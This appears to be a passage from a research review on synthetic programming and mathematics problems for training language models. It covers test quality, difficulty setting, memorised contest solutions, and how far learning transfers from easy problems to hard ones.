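Suppose a program has to count the ways dice with faces from 2 to 6 can add up to a given total, ignoring order. For a total of 6 there are four ways (6, 4 + 2, 3 + 3 and 2 + 2 + 2). If the tests use only the totals 2, 3 and 4, the correct outputs are 1, 1 and 2. A program that mistakenly counts 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 as different ways gives the same three outputs and passes. A test with a total of 5 would catch the mistake, because the program would output 3 instead of 2. In reinforcement learning with only the first three tests, this program would earn the same reward as a correct one.

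Tests also need to include a large total, because a program that is too slow can still pass on small ones. A program that lists combinations one by one can easily handle a total of 100, which has about 8,500, but not a total of 100,000, which has nearly 6 quadrillion. A better program builds up a table of counts, one face at a time, and needs about 500,000 additions for the larger total.

To get the expected outputs for each problem, Sancaktar and colleagues had a language model write a reference program along with the problem statement, then ran that program on the chosen inputs. These outputs can be wrong if the program doesn't solve the problem as stated.

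Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *X-Coder*, used a vote instead. Their training set contains no real problems, solutions or tests, although the models that wrote it had presumably seen plenty of them. They built it as follows:

1. OpenAI's o3-mini writes a problem.
2. DeepSeek-R1 writes test inputs, either directly or by calling a software library that produces large and unusual ones.
3. DeepSeek-R1 and a large Qwen3 model write several solutions. A computer runs them all on every input, and the most common output becomes the correct one.
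4. The solution that does best on half of the tests, with extra weight on the harder inputs, becomes the reference solution if it also does well on the other half.
5. GPT-5 attempts the problem. If it passes none of the tests, the problem is dropped, which removes about 37% of them.

On real problems with known outputs, a vote among eight solutions was right 94.7% of the time. If the errors fell at random, only 58% of ten-test sets would have no errors. The errors probably cluster, though, because a solver that misreads a problem statement gets many outputs wrong at once. People who checked 150 of the synthetic problems judged 90% to be well defined and put the accuracy of both the voted outputs and the reference solutions at 87.3%.

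A reward based on the share of tests passed, as in Wu and colleagues' reinforcement learning, can soften the effect of such errors. A correct program that fails one mislabelled test out of ten still receives 0.9. But wrong programs also receive partial reward. With tests on totals from 2 to 5, the program that counts 2 + 3 twice would receive 0.75.

Benchmarks can also have weak tests. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report on a new base model, describes how specialists corrected or extended some tests in BigCodeBench, a set of practical Python tasks, because the originals didn't adequately check what the programs were meant to do.

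### Ways to set the difficulty

Raising the input limit can make a programming problem require a new idea, even if the rest of the statement stays the same, whereas adding digits to a multiplication only makes it longer. The dice problem can be solved by listing combinations when totals go up to 100, but the solver has to think of the table when they go up to 100,000.

A problem can also combine several algorithms. *QueST* starts from TACO, a collection of about 25,000 real contest problems with human difficulty labels from 1 to 5. Its pipeline links two concepts more strongly if they often occur in the same problem and if those problems have high difficulty labels. A random walk along these links picks the concepts for a new problem. Wu and colleagues also pick a compatible set of concepts before asking a language model for a problem, because models that do both at once tend to oversimplify.

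Contest sites provide another measure of difficulty. Codeforces, one of the largest, uses contestants' results to rate problems on the same scale as the contestants. This resembles item response theory, with people as the test-takers.

New problems have no contestants, so *QueST* estimates difficulty from disagreement among solutions. It has GPT-4o write test inputs and several solutions, then runs each solution on each input. The difficulty is 1 minus the average share of solutions that give the most common output. With eight solutions and two inputs, if six solutions agree on the first output and four on the second, the average share is 62.5% and the difficulty is 1 − 0.625 = 0.375.

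*QueST* then uses this number to train the problem writer, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The writer produces eight problems from each prompt, and only the one with the most disagreement goes into its training data. The method therefore favours ambiguous statements as well as hard ones. A filter removes a problem if more than half of its outputs are missing because the code failed to run, but it can miss ambiguous problems, because code written for any of their readings can still work.

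### A teacher that revises its own problems

Sancaktar and colleagues adjust difficulty by solve rate. A teacher model writes a problem inspired by a snippet of existing code, and a student model tries it 32 times. The teacher then receives the solve rate, with examples of right and wrong solutions, and revises the problem. It makes the problem harder if the solve rate is above 65% and easier if the student never succeeds. Each snippet goes through six turns.

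The dice problem comes from one of these runs, which started from a snippet that solved a simple contest puzzle about dice. The teacher's first problem was to count the combinations that reach a total, and the student solved it in seven of eight attempts. In the second turn, the teacher limited the number of dice. With at most two dice, a total of 6 has three combinations instead of four, and the solver must track the number of dice as well as the sum. The student solved this version in two of eight attempts. This example used eight attempts per turn, while the main runs used 32.

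After filtering, this method left about four times as many usable problems as asking for the same number of new problems independently. Much of the improvement comes from letting the teacher repair badly formatted or impossible problems.

OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B served as both the teacher, with high reasoning effort, and the student, with low effort. It was not one of the models later trained on the problems. A "medium" problem is one that GPT-OSS-120B solves about half the time, and such a problem may be very hard for a much smaller 8-billion-parameter model.

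### Adding synthetic problems to real ones

Sancaktar and colleagues trained three models with GRPO on 25,000 real contest problems, with and without 20,000 synthetic ones. The number of updates stayed the same, so each problem came up less often in the larger set. They repeated each run two or three times and plotted the scores as curves. The directions were:

| Model | LiveCodeBench | MATH-500 and AIME 2024 |
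|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B Instruct | Higher | Higher |
| Qwen3-8B Base | Higher | About the same or slightly lower |
| Qwen2.5-32B Base | Higher | Higher |

For Qwen3-8B, training on the mixed set also beat training on 81,000 real problems on every LiveCodeBench split except medium. This comparison is more convincing than the one with 25,000 because the mixed set had far fewer problems in total, so something other than quantity must have helped, most likely variety. Adding synthetic problems inspired by random open-source code also worked better than adding ones inspired by real contest solutions, which partly repeat the problems already in the set.

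The effect on mathematics is less consistent. The same kind of added data improved two models and had no effect on the third, so a result from one base model doesn't reliably predict the result for another.

Training on synthetic problems alone matched the overall LiveCodeBench score of training on real ones, but most of the gain was on easy problems, and the score on medium problems fell. The synthetic problems were also mostly easy. In a collection of about 25,000 that Sancaktar and colleagues sorted for a later experiment, 40% had solve rates of at least 85%, and only 9% had rates between 10% and 26%.

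### Easy, medium and hard training sets

To separate the effects of difficulty, Sancaktar and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B Base on 3,036 problems of a single level at a time:

| Training problems | Student's solve rate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81–91% | Fast early gains, with signs of overfitting to easy problems |
| Medium | 41–59% | Slightly slower, but better on LiveCodeBench's medium and hard splits |
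| Hard | 5–16% | Much slower and behind on LiveCodeBench, though competitive on mathematics |

This fits GRPO's need for a mix of successes and failures. The hard set was probably harder for Qwen3-8B than its solve rates suggest, since those rates came from GPT-OSS, the stronger student. Qwen3-8B may go a long time without solving a problem that GPT-OSS solves 10% of the time.

They also tested whether easier versions of a problem help a model solve the hard version. The teacher started from hard problems and wrote 1,012 chains of three. In one chain, the easy problem is to find the angle between two compass bearings (350° and 10° are 20° apart, not 340°). The medium problem is to find the smallest sector that contains every bearing in a list. The hard problem is to find such a sector for each point on a map, based on the directions of the paths leading out of that point.

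Models trained on these chains solved more of the medium and hard training problems than models trained on unrelated problems with the same solve rates, but the benefit hardly carried over to the benchmarks. Benchmark scores improved modestly when training moved sharply from one difficulty level to the next, and didn't improve consistently when training mixed the levels.

Training on easy problems before hard ones produced quick gains on easy problems but weaker results on harder ones. Starting with medium problems and moving to easier ones gave more balanced scores and better results on the medium split, although gains on the hard split remained small. Starting with hard problems made results vary widely between runs.

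Sancaktar and colleagues' explanation is that early practice on easy problems reduces the variety in the model's attempts, which the model needs later. This seems plausible, but progress on medium and hard problems stopped or slightly reversed after the switch to easier ones. Perhaps all the gains came from the medium problems, and they acknowledge that the comparison with medium-only training needs more study. Starting with easy problems worked better for chained arithmetic, but there the untrained model could barely complete the long chains.

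In supervised fine-tuning, the hardest problems can be the most useful. The *QueST* experiments generated 50,000 problems, selected 3,000 in different ways, and trained a model on solutions written by Qwen3-8B, with eight per problem:

| Selected problems | LiveCodeBench v5 | Average solution length |
|---|---|---|
| Most disagreement | 39.3% | 14,200 tokens |
| Longest solutions | 38.4% | 22,600 tokens |
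| Middling disagreement | 36.4% | 14,100 tokens |
| Random | 36.3% | 11,900 tokens |
| Least disagreement | 32.4% | 6,800 tokens |

The sets with the most disagreement and with moderate disagreement had solutions of almost the same length, so length can't explain the three-point difference in their scores, though it may explain why difficult problems had an advantage in *ScaleDiff*. The best difficulty is probably higher here than in Sancaktar and colleagues' experiments because the model imitates solutions instead of relying on its own successes.

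Wu and colleagues compared their synthetic problems with OpenCodeReasoning, a large collection of solutions to real contest problems, using the same number of training tokens. The model trained on 25,000 synthetic problems, with eight solutions to each, did slightly worse overall than the one trained on OpenCodeReasoning, but better on medium and hard problems. Sancaktar and colleagues found the reverse when they trained on synthetic problems alone. Synthetic code doesn't seem to inherently favour easy or hard problems, and the mix of difficulty in the training set is a more likely cause of the difference.

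Wu and colleagues would probably have gotten better results by using the tokens for more problems. In another comparison, 64,000 problems with one solution each beat 16,000 with four, which beat 8,000 with eight.

### Four tasks from one function

The problems so far ask for a program. Sancaktar and colleagues also generated three other kinds of task, in which the model receives a program and has to reason about it. With the dice function, they might look like this:

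| Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Write the program | Count the combinations that reach any given total | A working function |
| Predict the output | What does the function return for 6? | 4 |
| Find an input | For which total does it return 3? | 7 |
| Break a claim | Find a total that has fewer combinations than the total just below it | 7 |

The last task comes from software testing. The model gets a function and a test it is supposed to pass, and must find a valid input that makes the test fail. Here the test would be that the number of combinations never falls as the total rises. It fails at 7, which has three combinations, while 6 has four.

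For Qwen3-8B Base, training on a mixture of 5,000 problems of each kind gave clearly better results on mathematics than training on 20,000 program-writing problems. On LiveCodeBench, the mixture scored slightly lower at pass@1 but higher at pass@10, and the overfitting to easy problems disappeared. The mixture also gave better results on mathematics than 25,000 real contest problems, for both Qwen3-8B and Llama3.1-8B.

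Qwen3-8B's mathematics hadn't improved with extra program-writing problems, but it did improve with the other tasks. Predicting an output means calculating step by step without a computer, and finding an input means working backwards from a result. Both are closer to a mathematics exam than writing code is. This comparison shows only that the mixture helps, and testing each task separately would show which of them matters.

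### Synthetic solutions and gold medals

Systems built for top-level competitive programming rely heavily on synthetic data, but much of it consists of solutions to real problems. In *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026) collected 22,000 contest problems and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash write 1.2 million solutions with full reasoning. That is about 55 per problem on average, with more for harder problems. In some of the examples, the model improves an earlier solution.

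They trained a version of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano, which has 30 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token. First it imitated the solutions, and then it practised with GRPO on 2,847 of the real problems. The table sets its results beside Wu and colleagues' models, which trained only on synthetic problems. The IOI is the international olympiad in programming for school students, and the ICPC is the main contest for university teams:

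| Model and test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Coder 7B, LiveCodeBench v5 | 17.5% | 60.3% | 62.9% |
| X-Coder 14B, LiveCodeBench v5 | 24.0% | 64.2% | 67.5% |
| Nemotron Nano, LiveCodeBench Pro | 17.6% | 70.7% | 71.6% |
| Nemotron Nano, ICPC 2025 | 16.9% | 47.3% | 51.0% |
| Nemotron Nano, IOI 2025 | 21.7% | 46.7% | 48.5% |

The X-Coder models' starting scores come from other publications that used different test settings, but the gaps are far too large for the different settings to matter. In all five rows, imitation accounts for at least 89% of the gain. When Ficek and colleagues skipped imitation, 30 updates of reinforcement learning raised the IOI score only from 21.7% to 24.9%.

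These experiments are strong evidence that training on a teacher's written reasoning helps, even on very hard tests, but weaker evidence that synthetic problems do. Ficek and colleagues used no synthetic problems, and the X-Coder models learned from solutions by much larger models, as did the students in the mathematics experiments. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100,000 *QueST* problems beat the standard Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench, but its training solutions also came from a much larger model, a Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters.

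The gold medals also depended on many attempts. With a single solution per problem, the trained Nano model scored 291 of 600 points on the IOI 2025 problems, below the gold threshold of 438.3. Ficek and colleagues then had it generate up to 200 solutions per problem in each of five rounds. They submitted ten varied solutions per problem in each round and fed the scores into the next. This raised the score to 468 within the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem.

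A larger Nemotron model, adapted for the contest, scored 535.4 on the IOI 2026 problems before their public release, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant. The run was unofficial but used the same time limit, internet restrictions and number of submissions. Programming olympiads are therefore now within reach of the strongest systems, but the hard split of LiveCodeBench is still difficult for many of the small models in these studies.

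Recent base models use synthetic programming data much earlier in training. Yandex included solutions to synthetic programming problems in the general pretraining of its 80-billion-parameter Alice AI model, released in November 2026. The finished model solves 60.4% of LiveCodeBench problems in one attempt and 82.9% in at least one of eight. In a smaller test run, an updated data mixture raised the average score on simple programming benchmarks from 74.7% to 79.2%. The update changed many kinds of data, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the synthetic problems.

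Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), also from November, covers a model with 501 billion parameters. The model made more than 100 million attempts during four weeks of reinforcement learning, with competitive programming as one of several subjects. Reflection saw no sign of a plateau as it added computation. Sancaktar and colleagues' runs on real coding problems plateaued early, but the two projects differ too much in model size, subjects and computation to attribute the different results to the problems.

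### Remembered contest solutions

Contest problems and their solutions are widely available online, so a model may recognise a problem instead of working it out. *The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied this with about 10,000 Codeforces problems. The researchers gave a Qwen3 model a problem with a specific input and asked for the output. The model couldn't run code, so writing a program was usually an indirect way to get the answer. They treat writing one as a sign that the model was trying to reconstruct a remembered solution.

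They tested the original statements, short versions without the story, and versions with the same calculation in an everyday setting. One original problem is about two rabbits hopping towards each other. In the short version, the task is to find the smallest whole number t that satisfies x + at = y − bt. In an everyday version, two road crews might start 10 kilometres apart and work towards each other at 2 and 3 kilometres a day, and the task would be to find when they meet (after two days).

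| Codeforces rating | Wrote code: original | Wrote code: everyday | Correct: original | Correct: short | Correct: everyday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 27.7% | 0.4% | 46.6% | 55.1% | 48.6% |
| 1200–1599 | 46.3% | 0.6% | 32.2% | 44.4% | 45.8% |
| 1600–1999 | 49.2% | 0.8% | 19.3% | 30.6% | 41.4% |
| 2000 and above | 44.9% | 0.8% | 13.0% | 24.4% | 40.6% |

On the original statements, the model wrote code much more often as ratings rose to about 2000, and slightly less often above that. It almost never wrote code for the everyday versions. Rewriting helped most on the hardest problems, where accuracy tripled. On the easiest problems, the model did worse with the everyday version than with the short one, perhaps because the added details only distracted it.

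Writing code is only indirect evidence of memorisation, since a model may also write a new program to organise its thoughts. Accuracy on the original problems was 18.4% when the response included code and 27.2% when it didn't, but responses to harder problems include code more often, so the code may not have caused the lower accuracy.

The nearly constant accuracy in the last column also looks too good, because Zhang and colleagues generated many of the inputs themselves and kept them small. On the contests' official inputs, the model's accuracy fell from 52.4% for problems rated below 1200 to 24.1% for those rated 2400 and above, while on one group of generated inputs it stayed close to 50%. Tests on small inputs may therefore miss much of what makes a highly rated problem hard.

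The rewriting also made a difference in training. Zhang and colleagues trained three models with GRPO on either the original contest problems or the everyday versions. The AIME scores cover the 60 problems from 2024 and 2025:

| Model | MATH: before | MATH: original | MATH: everyday | AIME: before | AIME: original | AIME: everyday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 78.3% | 75.5% | 80.3% | 15.6% | 20.0% | 28.3% |
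| Qwen3-8B | 79.2% | 81.2% | 81.0% | 23.3% | 20.0% | 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 58.4% | 74.7% | 78.2% | 16.7% | 15.0% | 23.3% |

The everyday versions led on AIME for all three models, by four or five problems out of 60. The original contest problems helped one model on AIME and slightly hurt the other two. The Qwen models ran with extended reasoning switched off, and all three models had to answer within about 4,000 tokens, so they had plenty of room to improve.

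Zhang and colleagues report a much larger gap for supervised fine-tuning, where training on original contest problems cut both Qwen models' AIME scores to 6.7%. That comparison is less fair because half of the data in the everyday runs came from an ordinary mathematics collection, which by itself would have helped preserve the models' mathematical ability.

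## How far learning carries from easy problems to hard ones

Most of the experiments so far changed the training problems but used standard tests. Fewer studies control the difficulty of both the training and test problems, so they can measure how far learning carries from one level to another.

### The case for easy data

The best-known claim in this area is that easy examples prepare a model for hard questions almost as well as hard examples do (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*). If easy data were enough, nobody would need to label hard questions. Those labels are expensive, and even experts get many of them wrong. In some areas of physics, people with or working towards a PhD miss as many as 40% of questions that have a definite answer.

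Hase and colleagues measured the share of the possible gain that easy data recovers:

(Easy − None) / (Hard − None)

"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks" measures what share of the improvement from training on hard problems a model also gets from training on easy ones, when it is tested on hard questions. If a model scores 40% with no training on either, 50% after training on hard examples and 48% after training on easy ones, the share is 80%. The paper usually found shares between 70% and 100%. In GSM8K, for example, the easy problems took two or three steps and the hard ones six to eleven. In science, the easy questions came from high school and the hard ones from college.

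They suggest that easy examples bring out knowledge the model already has. That fits their methods, one of which put only eight or ten solved examples in the prompt and changed no parameters. Ten questions can't teach a model college physics, whether they are high-school or college questions, so it is less surprising that the two kinds worked about equally well. The ratio also doesn't show the size of the gain. It would be 80% even if hard data added only two points and easy data added 1.6.

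Zhiqing Sun and colleagues made a more qualified claim the same year, in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. According to Kordi and colleagues, Sun's team found that models fine-tuned on easy tasks didn't necessarily solve harder ones, but that reward models trained on easy tasks could generalize to them. With reinforcement learning, training only on easy tasks could even beat training on tasks of all difficulties.

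The labelling argument matters less for puzzle generators, but it still applies to problems written by language models.

### Ten bands of difficulty

Kordi and colleagues tested the claim on a finer scale, using their item response rankings to divide each of six benchmarks into ten equal bands. They trained a model on one band at a time and tested it on the other nine, then repeated this for seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. All the training was supervised fine-tuning.

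The gains were largest in neighbouring bands and shrank with distance in both directions, until accuracy fell below that of the untrained model. The pattern varied by benchmark:

| Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad exam questions) | Training on the easiest band helped nearby bands, but the benefit faded quickly and was gone by the middle of the scale |
| BBH (mixed reasoning tasks) | Training on the hardest bands made the models worse at easy questions |
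| GSM8K | Moderate transfer for Qwen2.5 models, none in most bands for Llama models |
| ARC (school science, unrelated to the visual puzzles) | Almost no gain in any band |

Kordi and colleagues report these effects as a grid of gains and losses for each model and benchmark rather than as one average. Individual cells are noisy. A GSM8K band, for example, has about 132 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of more than four points. The overall pattern is more reliable because it recurs across models and benchmarks.

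The training method may explain some of the weak transfer from easy problems to hard ones. A model that imitates solutions also picks up their length and style, and in MATH the easier problems tend to have shorter solutions. Training on easy problems could therefore teach a model to stop too soon on hard ones. Style clearly mattered in Kordi and colleagues' experiments, because fine-tuning on MATH's own solutions lowered every model's score, and they had to replace them with solutions that the models had written. They also cut off answers at 256 tokens in testing, which is very short for MATH's hardest level, the only one they used.

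Reinforcement learning might work differently, since the model learns from its own attempts. Kordi and colleagues cite work by Pikus, Tiwari and Ye, who found that models trained with GRPO gained most from the hardest examples.

They attribute the conflict with Hase and colleagues to human labels, which separate difficulty badly. Many college questions are easy for a model, so the real gap between "easy" and "hard" may have been small. This is probably part of the answer, but Hase and colleagues also tried one model-based measure of difficulty and still found good transfer. They noted that the benefit may decline when the gap gets large enough. The two studies also measure success differently. When no training helps much, as on ARC here, easy data can recover most of a tiny gain and still show almost no improvement in the grid.

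### Doubling an AIME score with grade-school questions

Learning can carry beyond neighbouring levels of difficulty. In *Sharpen Without Search*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on GSM8K's grade-school arithmetic questions alone, without using the answers, and doubled its AIME score.

Their method, which they call sharpening, makes a model more likely to write the solutions to which it already gives the highest probability. Suppose a model can write only eight solutions to a problem, a correct one with probability 30% and seven wrong ones with probability 10% each. It will be wrong 70% of the time, even though the correct solution is the most likely one. Raising each probability to the fourth power gives 0.3⁴ = 0.0081 for the correct solution and 0.1⁴ = 0.0001 for each wrong one. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1, the chance of a correct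 answer is 0.0081 / 0.0088, or 92%.

Sharpening makes the most probable solution even more probable, whether or not it is correct. If the 30% solution were wrong and the correct one had a probability of 10%, the same calculation would cut the chance of success from 10% to about 1%.

A real model can write far too many solutions to list, so the training approximates this calculation:

1. The model writes 16 solutions to a question in blocks of 64 tokens.
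2. A frozen copy of the original model scores each block. When the scores become too uneven, the program drops unlikely partial solutions and duplicates likely ones.
3. An update makes the model more likely to write the solutions, with most weight on those that the frozen copy finds most probable.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also trained the same model with GRPO on GSM8K, this time with the answers. Both runs had 300 updates and 9,600 attempts. The AIME set has 60 problems from 2024 and 2025, with four attempts at each:

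| Training | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME, one attempt | AIME, best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.00% | 65.50% | 7.08% | 16.67% |
| GRPO | 91.13% | 74.50% | 8.75% | 16.67% |
| Sharpening | 95.13% | 78.25% | 14.17% | 26.67% |

Sharpening raised the number of correct AIME attempts from 17 to 34 out of 240. GRPO reached 21, and its lead over the untrained model is too small to mean much. GRPO was at a disadvantage because the questions were often too easy or too hard for it. In 234 of its 600 groups, all 16 attempts earned the same reward, so the model learned nothing from them. The two methods' AIME scores differ by less than two standard errors, and Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues warn that both runs were small.

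A model's AIME score can double without training on any hard problems, so a similar doubling after training on harder synthetic problems doesn't by itself show that the harder problems caused it. This caution applies to Motwani and colleagues' result, in which the score doubled after training on chained arithmetic, although unchained problems produced a much smaller gain there.

### Sharpening or new ability

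Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues point out that the number of AIME problems solved at least once in four attempts also rose from 10 to 16. They take this to mean that the model now solves new problems and doesn't just choose better among solutions it could already write.

Four attempts per problem are too few to show that the model learned to do something new. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt solves it at least once in four attempts 19% of the time. If sharpening raises that chance to 15%, the figure rises to 48%, even though the model has learned nothing new. Separating the two explanations would take many more attempts by the untrained model at the six or so extra problems.

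Their own results at a lower sampling temperature favour the simpler explanation. Temperature is a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely tokens, and lowering it requires no training. For Qwen3-8B-Base, it raised the MATH-500 score by 13.0 points, slightly more than the 12.75 points from sharpening at the normal temperature. For the 14-billion-parameter version, they also tested temperature on AIME:

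| Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME, one attempt | AIME, best of four |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, normal temperature | 8.75% | 25.0% |
| Untrained, low temperature | 12.92% | 20.0% |
| Trained, normal temperature | 16.25% | 28.3% |

Changing one setting could therefore produce more than half of the gain on a single attempt. Training improved results further and preserved more variety, but it gave the model no information about which solutions were correct, so it seems unlikely to have produced new mathematical ideas.

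The gain also depends on how much sharpening is left to do. Lowering the temperature raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 by only 0.6 points, and the training raised it by only 3.25. This suggests that a base model with widely scattered answers will gain a lot from many kinds of practice, while a model that has already had a lot of training will gain little.

Yue and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning with verified rewards also works mostly by making existing solutions more likely. Unlike sharpening, verified rewards can promote a correct solution that the model is unlikely to write, but the model still has to write it at least occasionally. The best evidence here for a new ability is still that Motwani and colleagues' model succeeded on longer chains than those it was trained on.

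### Borrowing a teacher's ability

The difficulty of the training problems matters even less when the student learns from a stronger model. Li, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, studied on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own attempt and each update moves its probability for a token toward the teacher's. This method doesn't check the final answer.

One study compared three sets of 25,000 problems from Big-Math: problems the teacher solved in all four attempts, problems it solved in none, and a random sample. For every pair of teacher and student, the three sets led to nearly the same final accuracy, averaged over six tests that ranged from MATH-500 to olympiad problems. The problems the teacher never solved presumably include some with faulty reference answers, but these do no harm because the training never uses the reference answers.

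Training only on GSM8K, or only on the hardest part of DeepMath-103K, gave a little over 80% of the gain from training on the random Big-Math problems. A broad mixture is therefore better than either extreme, but the difference is small given how much harder DeepMath's hardest problems are than grade-school arithmetic.

They then selected problems by the student's own success in four attempts:

| Problems kept | 1.5B student, average of six tests | 7B student, average of six tests |
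|---|---|---|
| All | 41.4% | 52.4% |
| Never solved | 41.4% | 52.1% |
| Always solved | 41.4% | 52.2% |
| All except those always solved | 42.0% | 52.8% |

With GRPO, the problems in the second and third rows would be close to useless. In distillation they cost at most 0.3 points.

This doesn't show that easy problems contain the skills for hard ones, because the teachers had already learned to reason at length, many of them through reinforcement learning on mathematics. The student learns to reason that way whatever the prompt. The choice of teacher mattered much more than the choice of problems. When the teacher was built from the same base model as the student, the student came close to the teacher's level, even on chains of linked problems that the training never included. A stronger teacher with a different origin produced a weaker student, and its 7-billion-parameter student hardly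 improved on the linked problems.

### The same procedure in a different form

A hard problem can be longer than the practice problems or look different from them. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (Lin, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) compares these two kinds of difference on the same planning task.

Suppose a cook needs 10 minutes to boil water and 5 to chop vegetables, then 20 to simmer the soup once both are done. Setting the table takes 15 minutes and can happen at any time. With enough helpers, dinner takes 30 minutes, the length of the longest chain of steps that have to wait for each other. Lin and colleagues presented problems like this in three forms:

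- **Words**, as in the example.
- **A graph**, given as a list of numbered points, the time each one takes and the links between them. The model has to find the longest path.
- **Code**, where the model gets a Python function that finds the longest path and has to work out what it returns.

Each experiment trained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on one form, using GRPO and three kinds of fine-tuning, and tested them on all three forms.

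Training Qwen models on plans with at most 14 steps and links combined improved their accuracy on larger plans under every method except fine-tuning on answers without reasoning. GRPO did best. Accuracy still declined as plans grew, so the models had not learned a procedure that works at any size.

Models had much more trouble when the form of the problem changed. Those that did well on graphs or code usually gained little or nothing on the worded problems, and sometimes got worse. After training on graphs, a small Qwen model failed to recognize the graph in the worded problems and added up all the times, which would give 50 minutes in the dinner example.

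Training on graphs did help, however, when training on worded problems followed it. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 78.2% of the worded test problems after 40 GRPO updates on graphs and then 40 on worded problems. It solved 69.8% when all 80 updates were on worded problems, and 43.1% when the worded problems came before the graphs. It had evidently learned something useful from the graphs but needed training on worded problems before it could apply it. This didn't work with every form, since starting with code gave a worse result than 40 updates on worded problems alone.

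The benefit was smaller in mathematics. On 200 of the harder MATH problems, a model trained first on Python versions and then on worded ones solved 43.5%, while a model trained only on worded problems solved 38.5%, a difference of ten problems.

These results are compatible with the gains on AIME from logic puzzles, even though the puzzles look nothing like a mathematics exam. A specific procedure helps only if the model recognises that it applies, but puzzles can also teach general habits, such as checking every case or working for longer, that a model can use on any problem. These habits could improve AIME scores without the model recognising a puzzle's procedure in an exam problem.

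### Harder instances, new combinations and new ideas

Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, separated three ways in which a test problem can go beyond the practice problems. They wrote 40 generators for topics from arithmetic to geometry and built matching sets for training and testing:

| What is new in the test | Practice problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| A harder instance | Count the rectangles formed by the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon | Do the same for a regular 12-sided polygon |
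| A combination of skills | Find the highest common factor of two whole numbers; separately, find the roots of a polynomial | Find the highest common factor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 (x² + 1) |
| An idea | How many five-letter words can you form from three c's, two a's and two t's? (130) | How many n-letter words can you form from n − 1 each of a, b and c? (3ⁿ − 3) |

The practice problem in the last row calls for casework on the number of c's. In the test problem, the number of cases grows with n. The shortcut is to count all 3ⁿ words as if the letters were unlimited and subtract the three impossible words, which use the same letter n times.

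In each experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on 1,000 problems. The gains were often large even on problems harder than those used in training. In zebra puzzles, where the solver uses clues to match people to attributes, the model's accuracy started at about 30%. It rose 61 points at the two difficulty levels used in training and 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, accuracy rose 31 points at the training levels but only 8 on harder problems.

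In some topics, the gains also disappeared quickly as the problems got harder. Training on level 1 and 2 problems about highest common factors raised the score on level 3 from 6% to 10%, but the score on level 5 stayed at 3%. Adding levels 3 and 4 to the training didn't raise it either. A higher level mainly means larger numbers in these problems, so training on a calculation can fail to improve results even on longer versions of it.

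Training helped less on problems that combined two practised skills. It raised the score on one skill, counting shapes in rotated polygons, by almost 70 points from 13%, but most gains on combined problems were around six points or less, and there was no gain when common factors were combined with polynomial roots. The two best pairs of skills gained 7.5 and 15 points. Those gains shrank or disappeared when Sun and colleagues replaced the practised skills with similar ones, so the model seems able to combine skills to some extent when they closely match those in the test.

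On problems that needed a new idea, the score usually stayed near zero. In one setting it rose by ten points, but the model was still using the old method and succeeded only where that method happened to work. In another setting, where the problems were about the rank of a matrix, the model already solved 70% of the test problems before training. Training raised its score on the practice problems by 56 points but lowered its score on the test problems by 30 points.

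The failure on new ideas is unsurprising, because every practice problem rewarded the familiar method and gave the model no incentive to try another. On the matrix problems, training made the model rely more on a method that didn't fit. The experiment shows that 1,000 drill problems don't produce new ideas, but leaves open whether reinforcement learning can. The failure also isn't a limit of language models in general, since the strongest systems of late 2026 solve research problems.

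### Why the results disagree

These studies reach different results mainly because the ability to solve the hard problems came from different sources. It was already in the model in the prompting experiments of Hase and colleagues and in sharpening, and it came from the teacher in on-policy distillation. In these cases the practice problems mostly serve to get the model writing, and almost any problems work. The same is probably true of Seegmiller and colleagues' paraphrased problems. When the model has to learn the ability from the practice problems themselves, as in the experiments of Kordi and colleagues and in *OMEGA*, how far those problems are from the test problems matters a great deal.

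The size of the difficulty gap is therefore by itself a weak predictor of whether learning carries over. GSM8K and AIME differ more in difficulty than any two bands of GSM8K, yet sharpening had an effect on AIME, while training on one GSM8K band hardly improved the Llama models on another.

How far learning carries depends heavily on what the harder problem demands. Training on easy problems helps most with longer versions of the same problem, at least for the first level or two of added difficulty. It helps less with problems that require new combinations of familiar skills, and hardly at all with those that require new ideas. Results on the highest-rated problems stayed flat after Wong and colleagues' puzzle training, which fits this pattern. In the ScaleLogic results, the kind of step used in the training problems also mattered.

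AIME contains problems of all these kinds. A model that scores 7% can probably solve many of the other problems but usually gets them wrong through a slip or a bad start. It can double its score by getting more of those right. A model that already solves every problem within its ability can't improve this way, so easy practice should help it very little.

Experiments with synthetic problems could use a stricter baseline, in which the untrained model attempts each competition problem many times and its most common answer is scored. This score is a rough estimate of how much sharpening alone could achieve, since sharpening helps only when the model already leans towards the right answer. If a model trained on harder problems beats that score with a single attempt per problem, sharpening can't fully explain the gain.

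## Gains that belong to the benchmark or the base model

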